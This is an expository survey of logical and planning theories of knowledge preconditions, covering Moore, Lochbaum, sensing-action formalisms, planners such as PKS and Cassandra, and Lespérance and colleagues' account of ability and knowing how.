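One could repair this by having the operator for actual ability also require that the agent's beliefs about recipes and parameters be true. That would still not require knowledge, since if Carol had correctly guessed John's new address and felt sure of it for no good reason, her letter would arrive even though she didn't know the address.

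The definition of has.recipe also treats basic-level acts differently from acts with component acts. For an act with component acts, the agent only has to believe that the recipe is correct, so a cook who is wrong about how to make hollandaise still "has a recipe" for it. For a basic-level act, the agent must believe that the act is basic-level, and the belief must be true. Someone who wrongly thinks they can wiggle their ears at will therefore has no recipe for doing so, not even an empty one. Lochbaum does not comment on the difference.

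### Recipes without parameters

Lochbaum kept has.recipe and id.params independent because, as in the hijacking example, someone can know a recipe without having any particular object in mind. The agent needs a particular object only when it commits to acting.

Moore's single requirement, that the agent know which action a description names, does not distinguish lacking a recipe from being unable to identify its parameters. Neither the heir nor a locksmith who has never seen the safe knows which action "opening the safe" is, but the heir needs someone to explain the dial, while the locksmith needs the combination. With two conditions, the theory can distinguish these cases and predict that the two people will ask different questions.

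The conditions may not be completely independent, because the description an agent needs can depend on the recipe it means to use. F depends on the act-type and the parameter, but not on the recipe. Suppose that Carol's only way of visiting people is to walk to the right street and look for the house, while Dan always takes a taxi. Neither has seen John's new house, but both have its address. The address is enough for Dan, who can read it to the driver, but not for Carol, who has no map and does not know the street.

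Carol and Dan want to perform the same act, visiting John. If an address satisfies F for visits, Carol meets both conditions and still can't make the visit. If F requires knowing what the house looks like or where it is, Dan fails the identify-parameters condition, although he could get there by taxi.

The first result is less serious because Carol's recipe includes the component act of walking to the house, and F can require a location for that act. She cannot identify one, so she does not have a full plan. In the second case, Dan has already failed the condition for the larger act, and meeting the conditions for the component acts cannot change that. F should therefore accept any description that would serve some way of performing the act, and apply the stricter tests to the component acts. This makes id.params most restrictive near the bottom of a plan, where Moore also placed the requirement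 by defining Puton in terms of simple hand movements.

### What counts as identifying something?

Lochbaum calls F an oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that supplies correct answers without explaining how it finds them. The definitions make the standard for a good description depend on the act, but rely on F to determine that standard. Lochbaum treated a more precise account of identification as outside the scope of the work and referred readers to papers by Hobbs, Appelt, Kronfeld and Morgenstern.

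This raises a worry about circularity. Mailing a letter requires a postal address presumably because people can mail letters with an address but not with a description of the house's color. But if F simply returns whatever kind of description would enable the agent to perform the act, then id.params is true but explains very little, because it amounts to the claim that an agent can identify what it needs to act if it has a description that enables it to act.

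The condition is more informative when someone can write down the constraints in advance. The designer of a telephone program can specify that dialing requires digits, and the program can then work out that a caller who has only the description "the speech lab's number" still needs the digits. For a robot, Haas's account of effectors would supply the constraints, because the form of command that an effector accepts determines the form of description the robot needs. For acts such as visiting someone, nobody has a complete list of the descriptions that would be sufficient.

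F also leaves out who the agent is and what the circumstances are, both of which affect the answer. The description "the only yellow house on Cherry Street" is useless to a blind visitor and of little use to anyone on an unlit street at night. Davis and Morgenstern describe a similar case in conversation. Someone points to your dog and asks, "What is that?" A suitable answer may be "a dog" if the person asking is two years old, and "a Yorkshire terrier" if the person is an adult. If the vet is asking, the question may be about the dog's limp.

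The same notes treat "knowing what" more simply. Davis and Morgenstern admit that the distinction between rigid and non-rigid designators is murky, and adopt the convention that each theory specifies which of its terms are rigid. In their example, Edith wants to dial Frank's office number. She knows enough to do so if she knows a specific behavior that constitutes dialing it, and she learns one when she finds out that the number is 998-3123. If numerals are listed as rigid terms, this follows without further assumptions. Lochbaum's theory requires the additional premise that F accepts numerals for dialing. But F can accept an address for one act and not for another, which a fixed list cannot do.

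### What theories of reference add

The constraints that F returns come from theories of how people refer to things. Appelt studied programs that plan sentences the way they plan other actions, and such a program has to choose noun phrases that serve its goals. Kronfeld (1986), in *Goals of Referring Acts*, also treated referring as a planned action, and concluded that a theory of reference must explain what the speaker wants to change in the hearer's mind.

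Appelt and Kronfeld (1987), in *A Computational Model Of Referring*, divided the hearer's task into recognizing the literal goal of the utterance and recognizing and satisfying the identification constraints. For example, when Carol hands Dan a parcel and asks him to take it to John's residence, Dan must realize that he needs to be able to find the house, and then come up with a description that lets him find it. He may understand the phrase "John's residence" perfectly well and still not meet the constraint.

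On this account, the hearer works out the constraint from the request and its purpose, whereas the bare definition of F gives no source for it. Lochbaum's 1998 paper follows Appelt and Kronfeld, and lists syntax, meaning, the surrounding conversation and general knowledge of the world as possible sources of constraints, but it doesn't provide a procedure for combining them. The account also applies most naturally when someone has made a request. When Carol decides on her own to visit John, she has nobody's words to interpret, and must judge what she needs to find out from her knowledge of streets and houses.

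Kronfeld's work on individuating sets started from the philosopher Keith Donnellan's distinction between attributive and referential uses of a description. A speaker who uses "Smith's murderer" attributively means whoever murdered Smith, while a speaker who uses it referentially has a particular person in mind and wants the hearer to pick out that person. Kronfeld reinterpreted the distinction at three levels: how an agent represents an object, what a speaker intends in referring to it, and which expression the speaker chooses.

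The attributive use suggests that some acts require very little identification. The police can offer a reward for the capture of Smith's murderer without knowing who that is, but an officer who wants to arrest the murderer needs a description that leads to a particular person. Lochbaum's definitions can handle both acts. The individuating set always contains the original description, so if F's constraint for offering a reward accepts "Smith's murderer", the police satisfy the condition without learning anything more.

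## How does missing knowledge become a goal of finding out?

An agent that doesn't meet a knowledge precondition can make it a goal to get the missing knowledge, just as an agent whose hands are full can make it a goal to free one. Researchers call the goal of getting knowledge a knowledge goal, or a knowledge subgoal when it is a step towards some other goal.

Ann, who is unsure whether the last number of her safe's combination is 33 or 44, lacks only the combination. Her subgoal is therefore the formula for knowing *what* the combination is:

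∃x Know(Ann, combination(sf) = x)

A planner can look for an action that would make this formula true, just as it would look for one that frees a hand. To do so, it needs a description of how each action changes what the agent knows.

### How actions change knowledge

Moore calls an action knowledge-producing if the agent knows more about the resulting situation after performing it than before. Looking inside a box usually qualifies, but moving a block usually does not, even if the agent can see the blocks afterwards, because it could have predicted where they would be. Moore concedes that any physical action can go wrong and so may teach the agent something, but ignoring this simplifies planning.

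Even an ordinary action changes the agent's knowledge a little, because the agent then knows that it has performed the action. It can rule out worlds in which it did something else, and if it knew the action would have some effect, it now knows that the effect has occurred. A knowledge-producing action also rules out worlds that are inconsistent with what the agent observed.

Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, give a simple version of these rules. They describe a situation by a pair (s, Σ), where s is the real state of the world and Σ is the set of states that the agent thinks it may be in:

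```
Ordinary action a:     (s, Σ) becomes (result(a, s), {result(a, s′) : s′ in Σ})
Action that senses f:  (s, Σ) becomes (s, {s′ in Σ : s′ agrees with s about f})
```

In one example, a security door is closed and may or may not be locked. Pushing it opens it if it is unlocked but jams it permanently if it is locked. The agent can also flip the lock, which locks an unlocked door and unlocks a locked one. Σ, the set of states the agent considers possible, contains one state in which the door is locked and one in which it is not. Flipping the lock swaps the two, so the agent still doesn't know whether the door is locked. Checking the lock removes one of the states from Σ.

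No fixed sequence of pushing and flipping is sure to open this door. Pushing right away fails if the door is locked, and flipping the lock first fails if it is unlocked. The plan "if the door is unlocked, push it; otherwise flip the lock and push" would work, but the agent cannot follow it without knowing whether the door is locked, so it must check the lock first.

These rules also determine what the agent does *not* learn. Suppose a light is on behind the door in some states in Σ and off in others, and the light has nothing to do with the lock. Both kinds of state remain after the agent checks the lock, so the agent still doesn't know whether the light is on. A designer doesn't have to list everything that an action leaves unknown.

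### Reading the combination from a piece of paper

In Moore's main example of a plan with a knowledge subgoal, John plans to read a safe's combination off a piece of paper and then dial it. In Moore's theory, an agent can reach a goal by doing two acts in sequence if the first would put it in a position to reach the goal by doing the second. John therefore doesn't have to know yet which act "dialing the combination" is.

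Moore assumes that the safe is a safe, that John is at the safe and at the piece of paper, and that he can read. The remaining premise is about what John knows:

Know(John, ∃x (combination(sf) = x ∧ Info(paper, x)))

Info(paper, x) means that x is what is written on the paper. The ∃x comes after Know, so John knows that the paper has the combination on it without knowing what the combination is. Moore also requires x to be a standard name, such as a sequence of numerals, so a paper with the words "the combination of this safe" on it would not help.

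The proof that John can open the safe takes 59 lines, which fall into five stages:

1. **Lines 1–9.** From the premises it follows that John knows he is at the safe and at the paper, and that he can read.
2. **Lines 10–19.** Take any world compatible with what John knows at the start. In that world the paper has the combination on it, and John is able to read it. Reading has no physical effects, so afterwards the paper still matches the combination. John now knows what is on the paper, and that he has read it.
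3. **Lines 20–31.** Take any world compatible with what John knows *after* reading. It has the same numerals on the paper as the situation he is in. It is also the result of his reading the paper in some world that he considered possible beforehand, and in all of those the paper had the combination on it. The combination is therefore the same in every world he still considers possible.
4. **Lines 32–47.** John therefore knows the combination after reading. He is still at the safe, so he can open it by dialing.
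5. **Lines 48–59.** The name of the paper is rigid, so John knows which act reading it is. Since stages 2 to 4 hold in every world he considered possible at the start, he knows from the start that reading the paper will put him in a position to open the safe.

In one of Ann's worlds the paper has 11L-22R-33L on it, and in the other it has 11L-22R-44L. Whichever world is real, she will know the combination after reading the paper. She can therefore know that the plan will work before she knows what she will dial.

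The plan fails without the premise about John's knowledge, even if the combination is on the paper. If, for all John knows, the numerals are the combination of a different safe, reading them would tell him what is on the paper but not whether dialing them will open this one.

### The litmus test

An observation is often useful mainly for what the agent can infer from it. Moore's example is litmus paper, which turns red in acid and blue in an alkaline solution. The agent looks at the paper's color to find out whether the solution is acidic or alkaline.

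An operator of the kind that STRIPS uses could list two separate additions, that the agent knows the color and that it knows whether the solution is acid. But then the designer has to decide in advance which actions are tests for what, and the system cannot work it out. Moore instead gives three conditions under which an action is a test for an unobservable fact P by means of an observable result Q:

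1. The agent knows that Q will be true after the action if and only if P is true before it.
2. After the action, the agent knows that it has just performed it.
3. After the action, the agent knows whether Q is true.

Any knowledge-producing action that reveals Q meets conditions 2 and 3. Whether the agent can use it as a test for P therefore depends on condition 1, that is, on whether the agent understands how the test works. Suppose a chemist and a novice each dip litmus paper into an acid solution and see it turn red. The chemist starts with only the upper two worlds in this table, and the novice, who doesn't know which color means acid, starts with all four:

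| World | Color the paper turns | Possible after seeing red? |
|---|---|---|
| Acid solution, and acid turns litmus red | red | yes |
| Alkaline solution, and acid turns litmus red | blue | no |
| Acid solution, and acid turns litmus blue | blue | no |
| Alkaline solution, and acid turns litmus blue | red | yes |

The chemist is left with one possible world and knows that the solution is acid, while the novice is left with two and knows only that the paper is red. Someone who knows how litmus works but finds a red strip lying on a table fails condition 2 and also learns nothing about the solution.

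Moore proves that dialing can also serve as a test. If John knows the safe is locked and dials a sequence, he will then know whether that sequence is the combination. He has to know that the safe was locked, because a safe that was already open would be open after any sequence. The proof also assumes that dialing does not change the combination. So Ann can also satisfy her subgoal by dialing 11L-22R-33L. If the safe stays shut, she knows that the last number is 44.

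### An axiom for the knowledge relation

Moore wrote a separate set of axioms for each action. This leads to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating briefly what an action leaves unchanged. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, a theory with M actions and N properties may need almost MN axioms just to say that most actions do not affect most properties. The logician Raymond Reiter's solution was to write one axiom for each changeable property, or fluent, listing every way its value can change.

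Scherl and Levesque (1993), in *The Frame Problem And Knowledge-Producing Actions*, extended this solution to knowledge. Their main step was to treat the relation between possible worlds as one more fluent. K(s′, s) means that in situation s, the agent thinks it may be in situation s′. Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000), in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, write the axiom for an agent with two sensing actions. One is senseDown, which tells a woodcutter whether a tree is down, and the other is readCombOfSafe:

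```
If a is possible in s, then K(t, do(a, s)) ↔ there is an r such that
   K(r, s)  and  Poss(a, r)  and  t = do(a, r),  and
   if a is senseDown:        Down(r) ↔ Down(s),  and
   if a is readCombOfSafe:   combOfSafe(r) = combOfSafe(s)
```

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s, and Poss(a, r) means that a is possible in r. The axiom defines which situations t the agent considers possible after doing a. Each t must result from doing a in some r that the agent considered possible before, and a must have been possible in r. If the action was senseDown, r must also agree with the real situation on whether the tree is down. If it was readCombOfSafe, r must agree with the real situation on the combination. For any other action, the axiom's last two lines add no condition.

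An agent can learn something even from an ordinary action because of the condition Poss(a, r). In the woodcutter example, chopping is possible only while the tree is standing. A woodcutter who has chopped therefore knows that the tree was standing before that stroke, but cannot tell without senseDown whether it has fallen since.

Scherl and Levesque proved that in their theory sensing actions change only what the agent knows, and that ordinary actions change its knowledge only as they should. It also follows from the theory, without a separate axiom for memory, that an agent goes on knowing what it knew unless something relevant changes.

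They also showed that certain properties of K persist through any sequence of possible actions if they hold at the start. One is reflexivity, which means that the agent always considers the real situation possible. Petrick and Levesque (2002), in *Knowledge Equivalence in Combined Action Theories*, require it because they are modelling knowledge rather than belief. Lespérance and colleagues do not, so their agents can be mistaken. Suppose the woodcutter is wrongly certain that the tree is standing, and then looks. Down is true in the real situation but false in every situation the woodcutter considers possible, so the senseDown condition rules them all out. Since "knowing" a statement means that it is true in all the situations that remain, the woodcutter now "knows" every statement, including contradictory ones. Reflexivity prevents this because sensing never rules out the real situation.

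### Do knowledge subgoals need a rule of their own?

Steel (1991), in *Knowledge subgoals in plans*, objected to the usual way of getting knowledge subgoals into a plan: "merely stipulating that actions and operands must be known is a hack" (operands are the parameters an action is applied to). Steel proposed an account of acting under uncertainty in which these subgoals arise automatically. A plan must adequately describe what to do, even when the agent is uncertain. "Dial the combination" is not an adequate description for Ann, so her plan needs a step that makes it adequate. Steel concluded that plans with knowledge subgoals are very similar to ordinary plans.

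Moore would have agreed that a list of knowledge preconditions, one for each action, is a poor solution. But his definition of Can requires the agent to know which action a description names, so one could regard this as the same stipulation made once instead of many times. Steel derives the requirement from the purpose of a plan. The two accounts are close, because Moore also argued that knowing what an action is means having an executable description of it. Neither Moore nor Steel specifies what makes a description adequate, a question Lochbaum left to an oracle.

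An agent can reach an ordinary goal by changing the world, but this is not always an acceptable way to reach a knowledge subgoal. For example, a program that has to find out a file's size could overwrite the file with one whose size it knows. It would then know the file's size, but this is not what the user wanted.

### Planners that plan to find out

Pryor and Collins (1996) write in *Knowledge Goals* that most of the work on knowledge goals up to the mid-1990s was about how to represent them. Their program, Cassandra, constructs plans that contain them. In their view, planning is deciding in advance what to do, and a planner with incomplete knowledge cannot make every decision in advance. Cassandra therefore postpones some decisions and adds a goal of having the information needed to make them when the time comes.

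Knowing the combination is then a precondition of *deciding* what to dial, not of dialing it. Cassandra's plan for a safe has one branch for each possible combination, and the knowledge goal comes from the need to choose a branch. This works well for the security door, which needs two branches, but a safe with three numbers from 0 to 99 would need a million. Cassandra can only represent goals of knowing *whether* something is true, which is enough if the planner knows all the possible outcomes.

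Other planners avoid the branches by using a run-time variable, a blank in the plan that the agent fills in when it acts. UWL was one of the first languages for describing actions that fill in these variables. *Leap Before You Look* describes a later planner, PUCCINI, whose language, SADL, follows UWL in marking each effect of an action as "cause" if the action changes the world or "observe" if it only reports on it. An "observe" effect gives a value to a run-time variable. For the safe, the plan would need only one step to read the combination and one to dial whatever the variable contains. SADL also distinguishes goals of getting information from goals of changing the world, a distinction that the program with the file ignored.

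In PKS, the planner that Petrick and Bacchus, in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, designed, actions change a description of what the agent knows instead of a description of the world. The description consists of four databases:

- Kf contains facts that the agent knows, such as the size of a particular file.
- Kw contains statements that the agent will know to be true or know to be false by the time it acts.
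- Kv contains functions whose values it will know by then.
- Kx contains sets of statements of which it knows that exactly one is true.

Ann's uncertainty about 33 and 44 belongs in Kx. If she plans to read the piece of paper, the planner adds combination(sf) to Kv. This entry is defined to mean ∃v K(combination(sf) = v), which is Ann's subgoal. The planner can therefore check that reading satisfies the subgoal without considering any particular combination. It can also plan to branch on any statement in Kw, because the agent will know which branch to take.

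Bacchus and Petrick (1998), in *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge During Planning and During Execution*, explain why a planner has to treat planning and acting differently when its knowledge is incomplete. When a program plans to list the files in a directory, it knows only that it will find out which files are there. It learns their names when it lists them.

| Planner | How it represents a combination to be learned | Its plan after the reading step |
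|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | one possible outcome for each combination | a decision, and a branch for each combination |
| PUCCINI | a run-time variable that reading fills in | one dialing step |
| PKS | an entry in Kv | one dialing step |

PKS was developed because reasoning about possible worlds takes so much computation. If n statements can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible states of the world. An agent's knowledge is a set of such states, so Son and Baral count 2 to the power of (2ⁿ + n) pairs of a real state and a state of knowledge. With three statements, that is 2,048 pairs. Their approximations record only whether the agent knows each statement to be true, knows it to be false, or doesn't know, which reduces the number of states of knowledge to 3ⁿ, or 27 for three statements. Petrick and Levesque proved that, for theories of a restricted form, a similarly compact method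 agrees with possible-worlds reasoning on which basic facts an agent knows.

Petrick and Bacchus report that PKS scaled better than earlier approaches on many common problems, even though it searched for plans blindly. However, it can't represent every kind of uncertainty. For example, it can't record that one or both of two statements are true, so it can't solve problems that depend on reasoning through such cases. Petrick later added ranges of values, so that a plan can use a sensor that gives only an approximate distance.

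### Must an agent know how to find out?

Finding out is itself an action, so it has its own knowledge preconditions. John has to know which piece of paper to read, and Moore ensures that he does by making the paper's name rigid. If the paper is in one of several drawers, John has to find out which, and so has to know where the drawers are. Pryor and Collins hold that getting information is a planning task like any other and can be arbitrarily complex. Even seeing how a tossed coin landed may involve going to where the coin is.

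Each step in this chain calls for knowledge of something different, and the chain ends if it reaches an action the agent can already perform, such as looking around. Recipes end in basic-level actions in the same way. But the chain may never reach such an action. If the only copy of the combination is inside the safe, the subgoal of reading it leads back to the goal of opening the safe, and the agent has to find another source, such as someone who knows the combination.

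The agent must also know that its source will have the answer. Someone who searches a desk hoping to find the combination to a safe does not know that it is there. By Moore's definition, this person cannot open the safe by searching the desk, because the search fails in some of the worlds they consider possible. The definition may be right about ability, but it gives the person no reason to look, even though looking may well be the best thing to do.

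### When is finding out worth the cost?

Can also doesn't reflect how much effort or money a plan takes, so it doesn't distinguish between reading a piece of paper on the desk and flying to another country to read one there.

Sometimes an agent doesn't need to find out. In Moore's axioms, an open safe stays open when someone dials the wrong sequence. Ann can therefore dial 11L-22R-33L and then 11L-22R-44L without checking the door in between. The safe will be open at the end in both of her worlds, even if she never learns which sequence opened it. No such plan works for the security door, because a wrong guess jams it.

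When both options are available, the choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose Ann thinks 33 and 44 equally likely, each attempt takes a minute, and fetching the piece of paper takes twenty minutes. Trying the numbers takes a minute and a half on average, so she should do that without fetching the paper. If the safe shuts down for a day after one wrong attempt, guessing delays her by about twelve hours on average, so she should fetch it. Information is worth getting only if it could change what the agent does, so a chemist who is going to throw the solution away anyway has no reason to test it.

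Planners too can waste effort on unnecessary sensing. Weld, Golden and Etzioni point out in *The XII Planner* that an agent may need an elaborate plan just to make an observation, so a redundant observation can waste an unlimited amount of work. Their planner reasons about where its information is already complete and does not look there again. PKS has a simpler safeguard for some actions. For example, it considers inspecting an object for damage only if the agent does not already know whether the object is broken.

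Pryor and Collins argue that an agent in a complex and changing world must be able to tell when detailed information would help it decide. Planning for every possible answer is often impractical. Bacchus and Petrick note that such plans can become too large, so an agent may have to start acting, see what happens, and plan the rest afterwards. The XII planner alternates between planning and acting in this way. However, an early action may make the goal unreachable, as pushing the security door does when it is locked.

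## When does an agent know enough to carry out a whole plan?

An agent may have a plan that is sure to reach its goal and still be unable to carry it out, because at some step it will not know what to do. Lespérance and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two doors. It knows that there is a treasure behind one door and a monster behind the other, but not which is behind which. Suppose also that nobody comes back from the monster, so the agent can't try one door and then the other, as Ann could dial one sequence after another. Each of these plans is sure to reach the treasure:

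```
Plan A:  if TreasureBehindDoor1 then goThrough(Door1) else goThrough(Door2)
Plan B:  goThrough(DoorToTreasure)
Plan C:  [goThrough(Door1) | goThrough(Door2)]; AtTreasure?
```

In plan C, the bar means "or", and the question mark follows a condition that must hold at that point. So the plan is to go through one of the doors and end up at the treasure.

The agent can't carry out any of these plans. To follow plan A, it would have to know whether the treasure is behind door 1. Plan B describes the right act, but the agent doesn't know which act that is, just as Ann doesn't know which act "dialing the combination" is. Plan C leaves the choice of door to the agent, which can't tell which choice leads to the treasure.

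Programmers normally count a program as correct if it is sure to finish with the right result. All three plans meet that standard, so it is too weak for an agent with incomplete knowledge, which must also have enough information at each step to know what to do next. If one of the doors has a window, the agent can use a plan that meets both requirements:

```
Plan D:  lookThroughWindow;
         if TreasureBehindDoor1 then goThrough(Door1) else goThrough(Door2)
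```

### Moore's rules for plans with several steps

John, who plans to read a safe's combination and then dial it, doesn't have to know at the start what he will dial. Moore extended this to longer plans. At the start, an agent only has to know what to do first, and that at each later step it will know what to do next. Moore expressed this in three rules:

```
Sequence:     Can(A, (Act1; Act2), Q) ↔ Can(A, Act1, Can(A, Act2, Q))

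Conditional:  Can(A, If(P, Act1, Act2), Q) ↔
                 [Know(A, P) ∧ Can(A, Act1, Q)] ∨ [Know(A, ¬P) ∧ Can(A, Act2, Q)]

Loop:         Can(A, While(P, Act), Q) ↔
                 Can(A, If(P, (Act; While(P, Act)), Nil), Q)
```

Nil is the action of doing nothing, and an agent can achieve Q by doing nothing only if it knows that Q is already true.

Plan A fails the conditional rule because the agent doesn't know whether the treasure is behind door 1. Plan D begins with looking, so the sequence rule applies, as it does to John's plan. The agent knows in advance that it will satisfy the conditional rule after looking.

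Moore's rule for conditionals is slightly too strict, because it requires the agent to know whether the condition is true even when both branches call for the same action. Suppose the instruction is "if the treasure is behind door 1, look through the window; otherwise, look through the window". The agent can follow this without knowing where the treasure is. The later account by Lespérance and colleagues requires only that the agent know which action comes next.

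The loop rule has a more serious problem. It treats a loop as one round followed by the same loop again, so it explains the ability to carry out a loop in terms of that same ability one round later. Suppose someone proposes to open a safe by humming forever. By the rule, they can do this if and only if, by humming once, they can reach a position from which they can open the safe by humming forever. The rule is consistent with either answer, because both sides are true if we assume they can and false if we assume they can't.

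Lespérance and colleagues found that neither Moore's nor Morgenstern's axioms rule out that an agent knows how to execute an endless loop. Moore had noticed a similar gap in the rules for the *results* of actions, which were too weak to prove that an endless loop has no result. Moore fixed this by borrowing a rule that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had devised for proving things about programs. The rule lets one prove that a loop never ends if some condition guarantees that the loop will continue and each round leaves that condition true. But the rule for Can has no such addition.

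### Ability as a strategy the agent knows will work

Lespérance and colleagues define ability without mentioning programs. They use an action selection function, written σ, which assigns an action to every situation. One can think of it as a complete strategy that covers whatever situation the agent may find itself in. With some of the symbols put into words, their definitions are:

```
OnPath(σ, s, s′) ⇔ there is a path from s to s′ on which every action
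                   is the one that σ prescribes

CanGet(φ, σ, s) ⇔ there is an s′ such that
                    OnPath(σ, s, s′)  and  Know(φ, s′)  and
                    at every s* on the path before s′:  ∃a Know(σ(now) = a, s*)

Can(φ, s) ⇔ ∃σ Know(CanGet(φ, σ, now), s)
```

Here φ is the goal, and "now" stands for whichever situation the agent may be in. OnPath also implies that each action on the path is physically possible. The last line of CanGet applies Moore's requirement to every step, so the agent must know which action to perform at each one. For Can to hold, there must be a single strategy that the agent knows will get it to the goal.

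For the treasure, we can compare three strategies:

| What σ prescribes | Does the agent always know the next action? | Does it reach the treasure in every world the agent considers possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the door that leads to the treasure | no | yes |
| Go through door 1 | yes | no |
| Look through the window, then go through the door that leads to the treasure | yes | yes |

Only the strategy that starts by looking satisfies the definition. Lespérance and colleagues conclude that the agent can reach the treasure if and only if it is possible to sense whether the treasure is behind a given door.

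Agents in this theory can have false beliefs, so the definition has the same weakness that Lochbaum's has in the case of Carol's letter. If the agent is wrongly certain that the treasure is behind door 1, then going through door 1 leads to the treasure in every situation it considers possible. By the definition, it *can* get the treasure, although it will actually meet the monster.

### Felling a tree

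Loops are the main test of the definition. Lespérance and colleagues apply it to their woodcutter, who can look at any time to see whether the tree is down. The tree will fall after a finite number of strokes, but the woodcutter doesn't know that number or any upper limit on it.

The obvious method is to alternate looking and chopping until the tree is down. The corresponding action selection function selects chopping if the last action was looking, and looking otherwise. The woodcutter always knows which action the function selects, because it depends only on the last action, which the woodcutter knows by the axiom for K. If the tree needs three strokes, the path consists of four looks and three strokes, and after the last look the woodcutter knows that the tree is down. In general, a tree that needs n strokes takes 2n + 1 actions. The woodcutter considers infinitely many values of n possible,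 but the path ends at a felled tree for each of them. The woodcutter therefore knows from the start that the method will work, so Can is true.

If the woodcutter can't look, Can is false. Enough strokes would still bring the tree down, but the woodcutter would never know it had fallen, and CanGet requires the agent to know at the end that it has reached the goal. This result also depends on the woodcutter not knowing how many strokes the tree needs, since one who knew it needed exactly five could fell it with their eyes shut. Even if the woodcutter can look, Can is false if, for all they know, no number of strokes would fell the tree, though looking and chopping would still be a good thing to try.

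### Why a step-by-step definition fails

Lespérance and colleagues arrived at their definition after a simpler one had failed on this example. The simpler one starts from two observations. An agent that knows that its goal already holds can achieve it. An agent can also achieve its goal if there is an action after which, as it knows, it will be able to achieve it. They proved that their own Can holds in exactly these two cases, at least when every action is always possible:

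Can(φ, s) ↔ Know(φ, s) ∨ ∃a Know(Can(φ, do(a, now)), s)

This equation alone does not define Can, because it would also be true if every agent could achieve every goal. Moore's loop rule has the same defect.

The standard remedy is to choose the smallest set of situations that satisfies the equation, which logicians call the least fixed point. One starts with the situations in which the agent knows that the goal holds, then keeps adding any situation from which some action is sure to lead to a situation already in the set, until there is nothing more to add. The endless loop is no longer a problem because every situation in the set has a route to the goal.

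This works for the treasure. The set starts with situations in which the agent knows that it is at the treasure. It then adds those in which the agent is at the doors and knows which one to take, and then those in which the agent doesn't know which one to take but can look through the window.

For the tree, the set starts with situations in which the woodcutter knows that the tree is down. A woodcutter who has just seen the tree standing might fell it with one more stroke, but won't know whether it has fallen. Looking again without chopping will only show that the tree is still standing. No single action is sure to lead to knowing that the tree is down, so the construction adds nothing to the set and stops. The definition therefore wrongly implies that the woodcutter can't fell the tree.

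Lespérance and colleagues also tried defining what an agent can achieve in at most k steps. The treasure takes two steps, looking and going through a door, and the agent knows this in advance. The woodcutter's case is different:

Know(∃k: k strokes are enough)

∃k Know(k strokes are enough)

The upper statement is true and the lower one is false. Similarly, Ann knows that her safe has a combination but doesn't know what it is. A definition that counts steps requires the lower statement to be true, while the definition with action selection functions requires only the upper one, because it allows the path to have a different length in each world. Lespérance and colleagues left open whether some other natural equation has Can as its smallest solution.

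### Dumb and smart executors

An agent often has a program to follow, which may come from someone else, and the program may leave some choices open. Whether the agent knows how to execute it then depends on how the agent makes those choices. Compare plan D with this one:

```
Plan E:  lookThroughWindow;
         pick a door d and goThrough(d);
         AtTreasure?
```

An agent that has looked through the window may still choose the wrong door if it picks arbitrarily. If it thinks ahead, it realizes that the plan has to end at the treasure and uses what it saw to pick the right door.

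Lespérance and colleagues define a notion of knowing how for each kind of agent. Both notions use strategies that settle every choice the program leaves open. An agent can execute a program under a strategy if the program comes to an end and, at every point along the way, the agent knows either that the program has finished or which action comes next. In their definitions, δ is the program:

- **Dumb knowing how**, DKH(δ, s): the agent can execute δ under *every* strategy that it knows how to follow.
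- **Smart knowing how**, SKH(δ, s): there is *some* strategy under which the agent knows that it can execute δ.

A smart agent knows how to execute both plan D and plan E, while a dumb agent knows how to execute only D. Neither knows how to execute an endless loop, because no strategy makes it terminate.

The dumb notion assumes very little about the executor, so someone else must have checked that every way of carrying out the program will work. This makes it useful for delegation, since the executor doesn't have to know that the program will succeed. The smart notion assumes an ideal agent that examines all the alternatives before committing to one.

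An agent can have dumb knowing how without smart knowing how, even though the smart kind sounds easier to meet. Suppose a walker's program is to check whether a gate is open and to wait as long as it is shut. The gate is open and nobody ever moves it, but the walker doesn't know this. The walker has dumb knowing how, because they will check, see that the gate is open, and be finished. But smart knowing how requires the walker to know beforehand that the program will end, and as far as the walker knows, the gate might be shut and the waiting might go on forever.

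An agent that *knows* that it has dumb knowing how also has smart knowing how (Lespérance and colleagues, Proposition 11). The converse fails for plan E, but holds for programs that leave no choices open (Proposition 12).

### A universal plan

Smart knowing how is also connected to Can. Lespérance and colleagues define a program that applies to any goal φ:

Achieve(φ) = while ¬Know(φ) do (pick any action and do it)

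In words, the agent keeps doing things until it knows that the goal holds. Their Proposition 13 states that an agent can achieve a goal if and only if it has smart knowing how for this program:

Can(φ, s) ↔ SKH(Achieve(φ), s)

Smart agents therefore never need a more detailed plan. If such an agent can open a safe, "do things until you know that the safe is open" is a sufficient instruction. These agents would satisfy Lochbaum's has-recipe condition for everything they can achieve, because the universal program would serve as the recipe.

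Real agents don't draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. Most people who can see all six sides of a scrambled Rubik's Cube and understand how each turn moves the pieces still can't solve it, although the definition of Can implies that they can. They lack a recipe, so the has-recipe condition does matter for people.

How much detail a plan needs therefore depends on who will carry it out. Classical planning programs combined a very smart planner with a very dumb executor. Lespérance and colleagues point out many possibilities in between. An executor might be able only to compare sensor readings, or it might keep track of how its actions change the world. A smarter one might decide whether it needs to look before it evaluates a condition. A more capable executor leaves less work for the planner, but reasoning during execution may slow the agent down.

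### Related accounts by Davis and Levesque

Davis had independently developed a very similar account in *Knowledge Preconditions for Plans* (1994), with definitions for both smart and dumb executors. Lespérance and colleagues believe they could have derived most of their results from Davis's axioms. They report that Davis's account seems to treat endless loops correctly, but that Davis gave no examples of loops without a known limit and did not discuss the ability to achieve a goal apart from a given plan. Researchers in modal logics of knowing how also found ways to treat such loops, though in more restricted languages.

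Davis also assumed less about what agents know than Lespérance and colleagues, who assume that an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. Without this assumption, their step-by-step equation for Can is no longer guaranteed to hold. The equation implies that an agent that can reach a goal, but doesn't yet know that the goal holds, has some next action that it knows will bring it closer. But if the agent can't tell whether it already knows that the goal holds, for all it knows it has nothing left to do.

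In *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, Levesque (1996) asked what planning programs are looking for when a plan contains sensing actions. He defined a plan as a program in a simple language for robots, and a plan as correct if the robot would know at the outset that it would achieve the goal. He used this definition to analyze a small example plan and variants with redundant or missing sensing actions.

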